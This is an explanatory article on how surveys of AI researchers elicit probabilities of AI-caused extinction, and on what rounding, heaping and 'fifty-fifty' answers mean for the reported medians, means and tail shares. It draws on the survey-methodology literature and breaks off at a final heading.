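# Round numbers, "fifty-fifty" answers and small probabilities in surveys of AI researchers about catastrophe

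## What the surveys ask and which figures are reported

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often ask how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. Respondents answer with a number from 0 to 100 percent. This is an *elicited probability*, meaning a probability that a person gives when asked for one. Because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, the number expresses a degree of belief, and nobody can check it against a record of outcomes as they could a forecaster's 30 percent chance of rain. Respondents must form a view of the danger and then express it as a number, and the second step adds errors of its own. Researchers who study percent-chance questions on ordinary subjects find that answers bunch at 0, 5, 10 and 50, that some people write 50 when they mean they have no idea, and that people distinguish poorly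 between small chances.

The best-known figures on AI catastrophe come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey sampled 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Each time, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. These were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022, and six conferences and journals from 2023 on. Almost all the questions stay the same from round to round (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so we can compare results across years.

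AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15 percent responded. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses for the 2024 round, a rate of 10 percent. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents. It collected those answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

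AI Impacts defends the sample in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention extinction. Among the 2023 respondents who had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought, the median answer on extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as among all respondents. This is decent evidence that the figure did not come from a worried minority volunteering in large numbers. It is not evidence of how respondents chose their numbers.

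### The four questions that mention extinction

Every respondent who finishes the survey meets extinction twice.

One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge its long-run impact on humanity by dividing 100 percentage points among five outcomes:

- extremely good, with "rapid growth in human flourishing" as the example
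- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with "human extinction" as the example

People later quote the figure on the last line. Because the five entries must add to 100, a respondent can raise that entry only by lowering another. The line mentions extinction only as an example, so a respondent may have had a lesser disaster in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear which extremely bad outcomes the experts imagine, and some experts named risks other than extinction in their written comments.

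The other question asks directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment is there because AI Impacts also wanted to capture futures in which people survive but humanity's story is effectively over. Three versions of the question exist, and each respondent receives one of them at random:

- The general version asks about "future AI advances" causing that outcome, with no time limit.
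- The loss-of-control version names a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The hundred-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

The 2016 survey had only the five-outcome question. The general and loss-of-control versions appear in the 2022 results, and the hundred-year version was added in 2023. That year, 1,321 people answered the general version, and the rest split roughly evenly between the other two. Few respondents skipped the topic, though critics have sometimes inferred otherwise from these smaller counts. By AI Impacts' count, 97 percent of respondents answered one of the two types of question and 95 percent answered the other.

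The random split exists because wording affects answers, sometimes a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the first full report on the 2023 round, gives an example from the questions about timing. The survey asked half the respondents in how many years high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and asked the other half how likely it was to exist by given years. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

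All four extinction questions use an *open-ended response mode*, in which the respondent types a number with no scale or list of options on the page. ESPAI does use lists elsewhere. For example, when asked about the argument that AI could set off an explosion of technological progress, respondents choose among five bands, such as "about even (41–60%)". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) adapted the general version of the extinction question for an audience at Harvard and offered ranges instead of an empty field. The median answer fell in the range from 40 to 60 percent, and the analysis recorded it as the midpoint, 50, so that value came from the designers of the form. In ESPAI a respondent can type 3 or 7 as easily as 5, so any bunching of answers comes from the respondents' own choice of numbers.

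### Median, mean and tail share

Reports on surveys about AI catastrophe mostly use three summaries of the answers. Suppose that nine people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 80 percent.

The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, here 5. At least half of the group answered 5 or more, and at least half answered 5 or less. The median doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle, so if the most worried person had written 99 instead of 80, it would still be 5.

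The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 163 divided by 9, or about 18 percent. Larger answers contribute more, and the two highest make up 130 of the 163 points. Replacing the 80 with 99 would raise the mean to about 20 percent.

The *tail share* is the fraction of respondents at or above some threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, it is four out of nine, or 44 percent. It ignores how far above the threshold an answer lies, but it is very sensitive to the choice of threshold when several people gave exactly that number. If only answers above 10 percent were counted, the share would drop to two out of nine.

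The median answers to the five-outcome question need not add to 100 percent, although each respondent's answers had to. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives medians of 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent, from extremely good to extremely bad, which add to 80. The total can differ from 100 because the respondent with the median answer for one outcome is usually not the respondent with the median answer for another. The five mean answers, by contrast, always add to 100. The median of 5 percent for "extremely bad" therefore cannot be combined with the other four medians into the view of a typical researcher.

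### The headline results

The table gives the median for each of the four rounds, and the means and tail shares where the result summaries include them. All figures are percentages.

| Year | Question | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 5 | | |
| 2022 | Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 5 | | |
| 2022 | Direct, general | 5 | | |
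| 2022 | Direct, loss of control | 10 | | |
| 2023 | Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 5 | | |
| 2023 | Direct, general | 5 | 16.2 | |
| 2023 | Direct, loss of control | 10 | | 51.4 |
| 2023 | Direct, within 100 years | 5 | | |
| 2024 | Direct, general | 10 | 18.3 | |
| 2024 | Direct, three versions pooled | | 18.2 | 51 |

The medians up to 2023 come from AI Impacts, and the 2024 figures are those that Portfolio took from the new report. Grace and colleagues give the 2023 tail shares, meaning the shares of answers of 10 percent or more, only as a range from 37.8 to 51.4 percent depending on the question. The loss-of-control question had a median of 10, which requires at least half the answers to be 10 or more. The other three had a median of 5, which practically rules that out, so the 51.4 must belong to the loss-of-control question and the others lie between 37.8 and 50. The peer-reviewed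 version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, rounds the range to 38 to 51 percent.

In 2023, 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The 48 percent figure is also a tail share, with the threshold at 5 percent.

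On the general question in 2023, the mean answer (16.2 percent) was more than three times the median (5 percent), so the answers must have a long upper tail. The half of respondents who answered 5 percent or less contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, so its average answer was at least 27 percent. For 2024, when the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, the same calculation gives the upper half an average of at least 26.6 percent. Portfolio also reports that in 2024, 26 percent of the 1,489 people who answered any version of the direct question gave 25 percent or more.

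Most of the public discussion uses the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* correctly reported that half of the respondents in 2023 predicted 5 percent or more, but objected to how the survey framed the question. Shorter accounts report that AI researchers collectively see a 5 percent chance of extinction, which leaves out both their disagreement and the word "disempowerment". Other studies also use the figures for comparison. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI language models and compared their replies with the 1,321 researchers' answers from 2023. He adds that the models probably echo published expert polls, so the two sets of answers are not fully independent.

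In the table, the loss-of-control version has a higher median than the general version in both 2022 and 2023, which is odd if the medians are read as fine measurements of opinion. Losing control of AI systems is one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but random groups of that size should hold much the same views. AI Impacts uses the same reasoning when it argues that a median of 5 percent for the next hundred years implies at least 5 percent for all time. Applied here, the 10 percent median for loss of control implies at least 10 percent for the general question, but the median for that question was 5 percent.

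Between the last two rounds, fourteen months apart, the general median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean on the same question rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. A median can jump like this when many answers are at 5 and at 10 and few are in between, because a modest number of changed minds can then move it from one to the other. A check by AI Impacts suggests that many answers are indeed at 5. To see how much dropouts could have affected the 2023 results, it supposed that the least worried 5 percent had left early and that another 5 percent had skipped the later question. The true medians would then be at what look like the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the answers, and both of those are 5 percent.

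Every median in the table is 5% or 10%, although respondents could type any number. A researcher who writes 5 may mean exactly 5%, anything from 3% to 7%, or "small, but I would not rule it out". One who writes 50 may mean an even chance or may have no idea. What do such answers mean, and how much do they distort the medians, means and tail shares that AI Impacts and the press report?

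## Rounding: why stated probabilities fall on multiples of 5 and 10

Economists have studied round-number answers since the 1990s, mostly in surveys that ask ordinary people about their health, jobs and savings. *Heaping* is the bunching of answers at a few round values, which appears as spikes in a plot of the distribution. *Rounding* is reporting one value for a belief that lies somewhere in an interval around it. Analysts can measure heaping from the survey data, but they cannot observe rounding directly because the survey does not record the belief behind each answer.

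Suppose 100 people answer 10 percent. They may all think the chance is exactly 10 percent. Their beliefs may also run from 7.5 to 12.5 percent, with each person rounding to the nearest multiple of 5, or from 5 to 15 percent, with each person rounding to the nearest multiple of 10. The analyst sees the same 100 answers in every case.

The richest data come from the US Health and Retirement Study (HRS), which interviews Americans aged 50 and over every two years and asks them for chances on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2006, interviewers asked 6,713 people how likely they were to live to 75 or beyond. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) tabulates the replies. About 38 percent of people gave a multiple of 10 other than 0, 50 and 100. Another 22 percent gave 50, about 20 percent gave 0 or 100, and 14 percent gave a number ending in 5.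 Only 1.3 percent gave a number that isn't a multiple of 5, and the rest did not answer. If people had reported to the nearest percentage point, and their beliefs had been spread evenly over the scale, about 79 percent would have given a number that isn't a multiple of 5.

### What a person's other answers reveal

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, developed a way to estimate how coarsely each person rounds. We can learn almost nothing about a person's rounding from a single answer of 10, but we can learn a good deal from their answers to twenty other questions. Someone who answers 12 to one question is evidently willing to use single percentage points, while someone whose every answer ends in 0 may not be.

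Their procedure, which they applied to the 2006 round of the HRS, has four steps:

1. Collect all the percent-chance answers that one person gave.
2. Find the finest kind of number among them. From coarse to fine, the kinds are: only 0 and 100; only 0, 50 and 100; some other multiple of 10; some other multiple of 5; some number from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99; and some other number, such as 7 or 23.
3. Take that kind of number as the limit on how coarsely the person rounds. A person who has given at least one answer like 20 or 70, and nothing finer, rounds to the nearest 10 at worst.
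4. Replace each of the person's answers with the interval of beliefs that would round to it.

Suppose Anna answered four questions with 10, 30, 50 and 80 percent, and Ben answered them with 3, 12, 50 and 85 percent. All of Anna's answers are multiples of 10, so she counts as rounding to the nearest 10. Ben's 12 shows that he uses single points, so he counts as rounding to the nearest 1. If Ben answers 10 to a fifth question, his answer stands for an interval of 9.5 to 10.5 percent, while Anna's 10 stands for 5 to 15 percent.

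| Person | Answers | Inferred rounding | Interval for a "10" | Interval for a "50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 30, 50, 80 | nearest 10 | 5 to 15 | 45 to 55 |
| Ben | 3, 12, 50, 85 | nearest 1 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 49.5 to 50.5 |

If Anna had written 35 instead of 30, she would have counted as rounding to the nearest 5, and her answer of 10 would have stood for anything from 7.5 to 12.5. This *interval reading* places the belief somewhere in the interval without specifying where.

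An interval that is wider than necessary makes the analysis less precise but still correct, while one that is too narrow may exclude the true belief and make the analysis wrong, which is much worse. An analyst could avoid the worse error by giving every answer the interval from 0 to 100, but the data would then contain no information. Even moderate caution makes the results much less informative. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* (Kleinjans and van Soest, 2010) describes the ranges that Manski and Molinari obtained for average expectations of survival as large and uninformative.

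How coarsely people round also depends on who is answering. Ying's bachelor's thesis, *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2017), repeats the 2010 analysis and applies it to a similar survey of older Europeans. In 2006, multiples of 10 were almost ten times as common as other multiples of 5 on most of the European questions, compared with two to four times on most of the American ones. Ying also quotes the instructions that HRS interviewers read out. They explain the scale with rain forecasts of 10 percent and 80 percent, so every respondent had heard two round examples before the first question.

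### How often the intervals are too narrow

Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, looked for answers that stand for a range wider than 10 points. He used the Survey of Economic Expectations, a US telephone survey that asked about uncertain quantities in two stages. For example, interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest amounts that $1,000 in a stock fund could be worth in a year, then for the chance that it would be worth more than some threshold.

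Suppose a respondent gives 950 and 1,150 dollars as the lowest and highest possible values of an investment, and is then asked for the chance that it will end above 900 dollars. The answer should be close to 100 percent, so a reply of 40 percent is about 60 points too low. Gouret allowed for people who use "lowest possible" loosely by letting up to 20 percent of the probability lie below the amount they named, which still leaves the reply 40 points too low. He counted an answer as *gross rounding* when at least 30 points remained after this allowance.

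Among multiples of 10 other than 0, 50 and 100, at least 8 percent were gross on a question about next year's income, at least 10 percent on the stock question and at least 21 percent on a question about future Social Security benefits. The true shares could be as high as 41 to 56 percent, because for many people the threshold fell between the two extremes they had named, and the test could not classify their answers. Clearly gross answers were much less common among multiples of 5, with only 5 of 154 on the income question (excluding 25 and 75, which Gouret counted separately).

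So the ten-point interval is too narrow for a noticeable minority of answers. But the test mainly catches answers that conflict with what the respondent had just said. A 10 counts as gross only if the respondent had implied that the event was nearly certain, so a 10 for an event they had implied was nearly impossible can never fail the test. Some of the failures may also come from people who lost track of a complicated telephone question. Gouret's figures give little reason to widen the interval for low answers about unlikely events, which are what most surveys of AI catastrophe collect.

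### Finer near 0 and 100 than in the middle

The 2010 method assumes that a person rounds equally coarsely everywhere on the scale. Giustinelli and colleagues found that many people don't. They pooled seven rounds of the HRS, from 2002 to 2014, averaging 107 answers per person, and first inspected the answers of 100 randomly chosen respondents. Many of these people rounded more finely near the ends of the scale than in the middle. They also seemed to favour 25 and 75, perhaps because these are familiar as "1 in 4" and "3 in 4".

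Both patterns held in the full sample of about 28,000 people. The economists divided the scale into a center, from 25 to 75, and two tails, and classified each person's rounding in each part for each topic. Overall, about half rounded more finely in the tails than in the center (45 percent on personal health, 61 percent on personal finances and 40 percent on the general economy). Only 3 to 7 percent rounded more finely in the center. Between 28 and 39 percent rounded equally in both, and the rest gave too few answers to classify.

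They also raised the number of fine answers a person must give from one to at least two. People who use only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 now count as rounding to the nearest 25, whereas the older rule treated a 25 like any other multiple of 5 and gave it an interval only 5 points wide. Under the new rule, Ben's 3 and 12 still show that he uses single points in the tails, so his 10 keeps its narrow interval. His 50 loses its narrow interval because he has given no other answer in the center, and his 12 no longer counts as evidence of how he rounds there.

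The tails here extend to 24 and 76, so a person who uses 10, 20, 80 and 90 near the ends and only 50 in the middle counts as "finer in the tails" without ever having written a 5 or a 3. Adding up the published types by their rounding in the tails alone shows more clearly how people round near zero. All figures are percentages of respondents.

| Rounding in the tails | Health | Finances | Economy |
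|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 10.9 | 22.7 | 9.3 |
| Nearest 5 | 25.8 | 31.8 | 24.9 |
| Nearest 10 | 46.1 | 36.8 | 49.0 |
| Only 0 or 100 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Not determined | 3.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |

Even on finances, the topic where it was most common, fewer than a quarter of people showed that they use single percentage points near 0% and 100%. Part of the lead for finances is probably an artefact. People answered about 66 questions on their finances and only 19 on their health, and more answers give more chances to find two that use single percentage points.

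Rounding also depends on the subject of the question. When interviewers asked for the chance of medical bills above 8,000 dollars in the next year, 7 percent of answers were values near 0 or 100 that are not multiples of 5, such as 1, 2 or 3, and another 12 percent were 5, 15, 85 or 95. For the chance of living to 75, the shares were 1.3 and 4 percent. People seem to give more precise numbers when an event is unlikely enough to require them.

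For rare events, this finer rounding determines whether an answer is usable. A person who rounds to the nearest 10 even for small probabilities has only two possible answers for any chance below 15 percent. A belief of 4 percent becomes 0 and a belief of 6 percent becomes 10, so two people who nearly agree appear to hold quite different views. In the middle of the scale, the same habit turns 46 into 50, which makes little difference. Rounding to the nearest 5 also leaves small answers less precise in proportion to their size. An answer of 50 stands for 47.5 to 52.5, while an answer of 5 stands for 2.5 to 7.5, a range whose top is three times its bottom.

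In 2023, half the answers to the general question about AI catastrophe were 5 percent or less. A researcher's use of 30 and 60 elsewhere doesn't show how precisely they meant "5". But 5 isn't a multiple of 10, so someone who strictly rounds to the nearest 10 could not have given it, and if we read the answer as an interval, it spans at most 5 points. A 10 could come from someone who rounds to the nearest 1, 5 or 10.

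### Is rounding a stable habit?

A person's past answers can help interpret their present one only if their rounding is not random from one interview to the next. Giustinelli and colleagues tested this with the twelve questions asked in all seven rounds. They sorted people into seven categories, the six kinds of number listed above plus one for those who answered nothing. From one round to the next, 41 to 44 percent stayed in the same category, and about 80 percent stayed or moved to a neighbouring one. Between 2002 and 2014, the figures were 39 and 78 percent. The researchers call this stability remarkable because a single unusual answer can move a person to another category.

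The 78 percent partly reflects chance, because most respondents fall into two neighbouring categories, "some multiple of 10" and "some multiple of 5". If category in 2014 had nothing to do with category in 2002, the published shares for the two years imply that roughly 29 percent would still have landed in the same category and 69 percent in the same or a neighbouring one. (These shares cover everyone interviewed in each year, not just the 8,348 people present in both.) The actual figures are about ten points higher, which shows real but modest persistence. The crude sorting rule must explain some of the gap between this and a fixed personal habit. Kleinjans and van Soest, who modelled seven rounds of the same study with a quite different method, also found that some people keep rounding coarsely year after year.

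People with more schooling and people with higher scores on the HRS's cognitive tests rounded less on every topic and in every part of the scale. For a white woman in her fifties with a bachelor's degree, the predicted chance of being in the coarsest rounding category on health questions was 3.1 percent if her test score was one standard deviation below average and 1.5 percent if it was one standard deviation above.

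### Why people round

A respondent may answer 10 for several reasons. They may have no belief more precise than "somewhere around 10" (*real vagueness*). They may choose a round number to show that the answer is approximate (*signalling*). Or they may be able to work out a more precise figure but not bother (*low effort*). Manski and Molinari suggested that people round to simplify communication, to convey that they know only part of the answer, or both, but said that the pattern of answers cannot show which.

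If rounding reflects real vagueness, people should round more coarsely where they know less. Gouret's data fit this. On the question about Social Security benefits at age 70, between 35 and 62 percent of people under 40 rounded grossly, against 21 to 27 percent of people aged 60 and over, who are closer to receiving the money. But he points out that younger people may care less about the question and put less effort into it, which could also explain the gap. The link between schooling and finer answers is similarly ambiguous, because education may bring knowledge, ease with numbers or patience with questionnaires.

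Comparisons of interview methods give some evidence that rounding reflects low effort. *Video in Survey Interviews*, which uses rounding as a measure of how thoughtfully people answer, reports that more people gave at least one rounded number to a live interviewer on video than in a self-completed web survey or in response to recorded video questions. The questions were about quantities, not probabilities. People may also round more in live conversation because they don't want to keep the interviewer waiting while they calculate. In either case, the way a survey is run affects how much people round, so results from HRS interviews may not carry over exactly to a web form that a researcher fills in alone.

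#### A model that separates rounding from "no idea"

Kleinjans and van Soest modelled each answer as the outcome of two steps. A respondent first declines to answer, says 50 to express complete uncertainty, or reports a belief. A respondent who reports a belief then rounds it to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. They assumed that beliefs follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 100, and that each person has lasting tendencies to round, to decline and to say 50. Their data were the same people's answers to four questions over twelve years.

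For someone who reports a belief, the chance of the answer 10 is then

P(10) = r₁ × P(9.5 to 10.5) + r₅ × P(7.5 to 12.5) + r₁₀ × P(5 to 15)

where r₁, r₅ and r₁₀ are the chances that the person rounds to the nearest 1, 5 and 10, and each P on the right is the chance that the belief lies in that range. The formula for the answer 5 lacks the last term, and the formula for 12 has only a term with r₁.

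These differences allow the model to estimate how coarsely a group rounds from the heights of the spikes. If a group's beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 5 percent of its members round to the nearest 1, 35 percent to the nearest 5 and 60 percent to the nearest 10, then 0.05 percent of the group will answer 12, 1.8 percent will answer 5 and 7.8 percent will answer 10. An analyst can work backwards from these answers, getting the 5 percent from the share who answer 12, the 35 percent from how much more common 5 is than 12, and the 60 percent from how much more common 10 is than 5. This method needs more than one spike, and it works only if the analyst has the shape of the underlying beliefs right. The shape is hard to get right when opinion clusters near zero with a long upper tail, as it does on AI catastrophe, because a true cluster of beliefs around 5 percent would look like rounding.

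The model partly tests signalling, since answering 50 to express total ignorance is the most extreme form of signalling. Rounding accounted for almost all the 50s on three of the four questions (receiving an inheritance, leaving a bequest and working full-time past 62). The fourth question, about future health problems that limit work, had more 50s than rounding could explain. The model cannot distinguish vagueness from laziness, because both produce the same coarse grid of answers. It also does not cover respondents who answer 10 instead of 12 to hint at doubt.

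#### Asking people why they rounded

Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, simply asked. They used the monthly household survey of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. In July 2024, households divided 100 percentage points among ranges of possible inflation over the next twelve months, a format much like the five-outcome question in the AI surveys. Of 2,972 households, 92 percent used only multiples of 5 and 71 percent used only multiples of 10. The survey then told anyone who had used at least one multiple of 5 that the answer looked rounded, and asked for the main reason. The 2,174 replies divided as follows:

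| Main reason | Percent |
|---|---|
| The rounded values reflect my actual expectations | 41.1 |
| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24.1 |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14.2 |
| I wanted to minimize the time required | 6.6 |
| Another reason | 4.1 |
| I am not familiar with the concept of probability | 3.7 |
| I would have preferred not to answer | 3.6 |
| I am not familiar with the concept of inflation | 2.6 |

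Dovern and Glas treat the 14.2 percent who chose "I was uncertain about my answer" as households that rounded to convey uncertainty. But people who felt uncertain without meaning to convey it could also have chosen that option, so deliberate signalling was the main motive of at most about one household in seven, and probably fewer.

A respondent who believes "about 10 percent" and one who believes exactly 10 can both truthfully say that the rounded value reflects their actual expectations. The 41 percent who chose that option must include both, so vagueness may not be rare. Low effort is also hard to measure. Saving time and preferring not to answer together account for about 10 percent, but "I wanted to simplify" might mean laziness or ordinary politeness in giving numbers. Dovern and Glas acknowledge that people can also misjudge their own motives, or defend a number after the fact by calling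 it their real view.

As a second check, the two economists used each household's probabilities to calculate how widely its inflation expectations were spread. Households that used more round probabilities had wider spreads, even after allowing for the number of ranges used. Other research finds the opposite among professional forecasters. But households that blamed their rounding on uncertainty had no wider spreads than households that gave other reasons, and the small difference could easily have come from chance. People who said they did not understand probability or inflation had the widest spreads.

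Dovern and Glas conclude that analysts should not use rounding to gauge uncertainty. This holds for their measure, the spread of a household's inflation forecast, but that measure may miss the kind of uncertainty that matters most here. A wide spread means that a household thinks inflation could turn out high or low. The household may still be sure of its probabilities, just as someone can be very sure that a coin has a one in two chance of landing heads. The best evidence that uncertainty itself causes rounding is a laboratory experiment by Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2014), but its task had nothing to do with expectations.

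The households' replies suggest that most rounding is habit or convenience, that some reflects real vagueness, though nobody has measured well how much, and that a minority is deliberate signalling. This mixture matters less for the interval method than one might expect. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that each person has an exact belief and rounds it. If a person instead has only a range in mind, say from 6 to 13 percent, and answers 10, the method still works so long as the range fits inside the interval that the analyst assigns. It fails when the range extends beyond that interval. Someone who has no idea has a range from 0 to 100, which only an interval covering the whole scale can contain, and will most likely write down 50.

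## When "50 percent" means "I don't know"

An answer of 50 percent can mean three things. The respondent may believe that the event is as likely to happen as not. They may have a nearby number in mind, such as 46 or 53, and round it. Or they may be using "fifty-fifty" as people do in conversation, to say that they have no idea. The survey records all three as the same number, but an analyst can learn much more from some of these answers than from others.

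| What the respondent means | Where the believed chance may lie |
|---|---|
| "The odds are even" | 50, or very close to it |
| "Around the middle" | 45 to 55 for someone who rounds to the nearest 10, and 25 to 75 for someone who rounds to the nearest 50 |
| "I have no idea" | Anywhere from 0 to 100 |

The "no idea" answer expresses *epistemic uncertainty*, which means not knowing what the chance is, rather than knowing that it is one in two. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, each either red or black. Clara has counted 50 of each and says the chance of drawing a red ball is 50 percent. David has not looked inside and says "fifty-fifty". If someone tells them that only three balls are red, David will switch to 3 percent, but Clara will want to count again before changing her answer.

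Survey researchers call answers of 0, 50 and 100 *focal answers* when they may stand for something other than that exact probability. They are most suspicious of 50 because so many people give it. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) gives examples from the HRS, a survey of older Americans. In 1998, 32 percent of nearly 19,000 people gave 50 as the chance of double-digit inflation at some time in the next ten years. In 2006, 24 percent gave 50 as the chance of a major economic depression in the next ten years.

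A high count at 50 is by itself weak evidence that people mean "I don't know", because people who round to the nearest 10 also answer 50. Since they also answer 40 and 60, researchers look for a *fifty blip*, meaning more answers at 50 than expected from the number of neighbouring answers.

### An empty field or a printed scale

The blip at 50 is easiest to see where 50 is an implausible answer. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed it in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking. They attributed it to the open-ended format, in which someone who has no idea thinks "fifty-fifty" and writes 50. In two studies, the blip disappeared when people received a scale with explicit response options. People using a scale choose a position between 0 and 100, so they are less likely to answer with the phrase.

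Interviews summarised in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) support this explanation. People who thought aloud while answering open-ended questions commonly said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, without meaning a number. AI Impacts uses the open-ended format for all its extinction questions, and that format does nothing to prevent such answers.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, used a large sample of adolescents and adults to study what makes the blip at 50 larger. People gave more 50s when a question concerned the risk to one individual ("How likely are you to catch flu this winter?") than when it concerned a percentage of a population ("What percentage of people will catch flu this winter?"). Children, less educated adults, people less comfortable with numbers and people judging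 events they felt little control over also gave more 50s.

These findings have conflicting implications for a question about AI catastrophe. Nobody can rephrase the question as a percentage of a population, because there is only one humanity, and individual researchers may feel they have little control over the outcome. But AI researchers are highly educated and work with numbers every day.

#### How much of the blip disappears

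The best test of the printed scale is the 2018 experiment by Bruine de Bruin and Carman. They asked 5,366 members of a Dutch online panel eighteen questions about health, including the chance of dying in the next ten years and the chance of catching flu with and without a flu shot. They randomly assigned each person to answer in an empty field, on a clickable line from 0 to 100, or on the same line with a magnifier that opened after the click. In the empty field, 31 percent of the answers were 0, 50 or 100, compared with 5 percent on the plain line.

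This comparison overstates how much the line reduces answers of 50, because the software recorded clicks to two decimal places and a click at 50.31 did not count as a 50. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after rounding every answer to the nearest whole number. The table gives the drop from the empty field to the plain line, in percentage points.

| Answer | As recorded | After rounding to whole numbers |
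|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |

The share of 50s fell by ten percentage points as recorded but by only four after rounding to whole numbers, so about six points of the drop were clicks within half a point of 50. Many people who would have typed 50 in the empty field apparently still aimed for the middle of the line. Some of the remaining four points may come from people who aimed for the middle and missed by a little more. So the printed scale shrinks the blip, but this much larger experiment does not support the claim that the scale removes it.

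Bruine de Bruin and Carman also checked whether the answers correlated with related facts, for example whether older people gave themselves a higher chance of dying. The formats did about equally well, and where they differed, the lines were slightly better. This is good evidence that the lines did no harm, but weaker evidence that they turned "no idea" into real beliefs, because moving an answer from 50 to 50.3, or even to 47, hardly changes a correlation.

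People can also use the middle of a labelled scale to mean "don't know". In a study that Hamm, Bard and colleagues presented at a medical conference in 2005, 316 men aged 40 to 70 judged risks related to prostate cancer screening on a labelled scale, before and after a lesson on the subject. Men who chose "don't know" more often on a knowledge test also tended to give more 50s on the risk questions (a correlation of 0.24 before the lesson and 0.20 after it), and 50s became less common after the lesson. The correlations are weak, so ignorance as measured by the test explains only a small part of who answered 50, but they are in the direction one would expect if some men used 50 to mean "don't know".

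A form made of ranges can hide a "fifty-fifty" answer in the same way. The Harvard survey used such a form, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the ranges, a self-selected audience and a differently worded question among the possible reasons why this was so much higher than the 16.2 percent among AI researchers. Someone with no idea would naturally choose the middle range, and that answer would look the same as one from someone who judged the odds to be even.

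### Asking people what they meant

Another approach is to ask people why they answered 50. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chance of surviving, or of dying, over the next ten years, and then asked whether the number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50 than when they had given another number. Less educated and less numerate people gave more 50s, which Bruine de Bruin and Carman traced to their greater tendency to say they did not know.

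People can misreport their own reasons, so the 2012 study also compared the probabilities they gave with facts about them. A person's chance of dying within ten years depends heavily on age and illness, so a real belief about that chance should depend on them too. The probabilities that people explained as "don't know" correlated less with age, diseases and visits to specialists than the ones they called good estimates. This is more convincing than the explanations alone, because respondents could not have produced the pattern by choosing a polite reply.

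In the 2018 experiment, half the respondents received a similar follow-up with four possible explanations. Two described the number as a relatively good estimate. The other two were "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "No one can know the chances". Further study could help a researcher who has no idea how likely AI catastrophe is. But a researcher who has thought about the subject for years may still hold that nobody can know the chance, and further study would not necessarily change that view.

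The HRS has also asked people to explain their 50s. In its 2008 round, interviewers asked people for the chance that shares in large companies would be worth more in a year. If someone said 50, the interviewer asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were just unsure. Gouret reports that 3,399 of the 15,727 people interviewed said 50, and that 2,124 of these (62 percent) then said they were unsure.

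That share may be too high. A person can think that share prices are as likely to fall as to rise and still feel unsure about it, so the two replies overlap. Some people may also have chosen "unsure" only because the question offered it, and would otherwise have defended their 50. But even if a third of the "unsure" replies came from such people, about four in ten of the 50s would still mean "no idea".

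In Kleinjans and van Soest's model, by contrast, rounding accounted for almost all the 50s on three of the four questions. Part of the gap is probably due to the subjects of the questions, because people know something about their own inheritances, bequests and retirement, while many know little about the stock market. Another part is due to the model's definition of rounding, which includes rounding to the nearest 50, so an answer of 50 can stand for any belief from 25 to 75. Someone with a belief that vague is close to having no idea, but the model classifies their answer as rounded.

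### Keeping, deleting or moving the 50s

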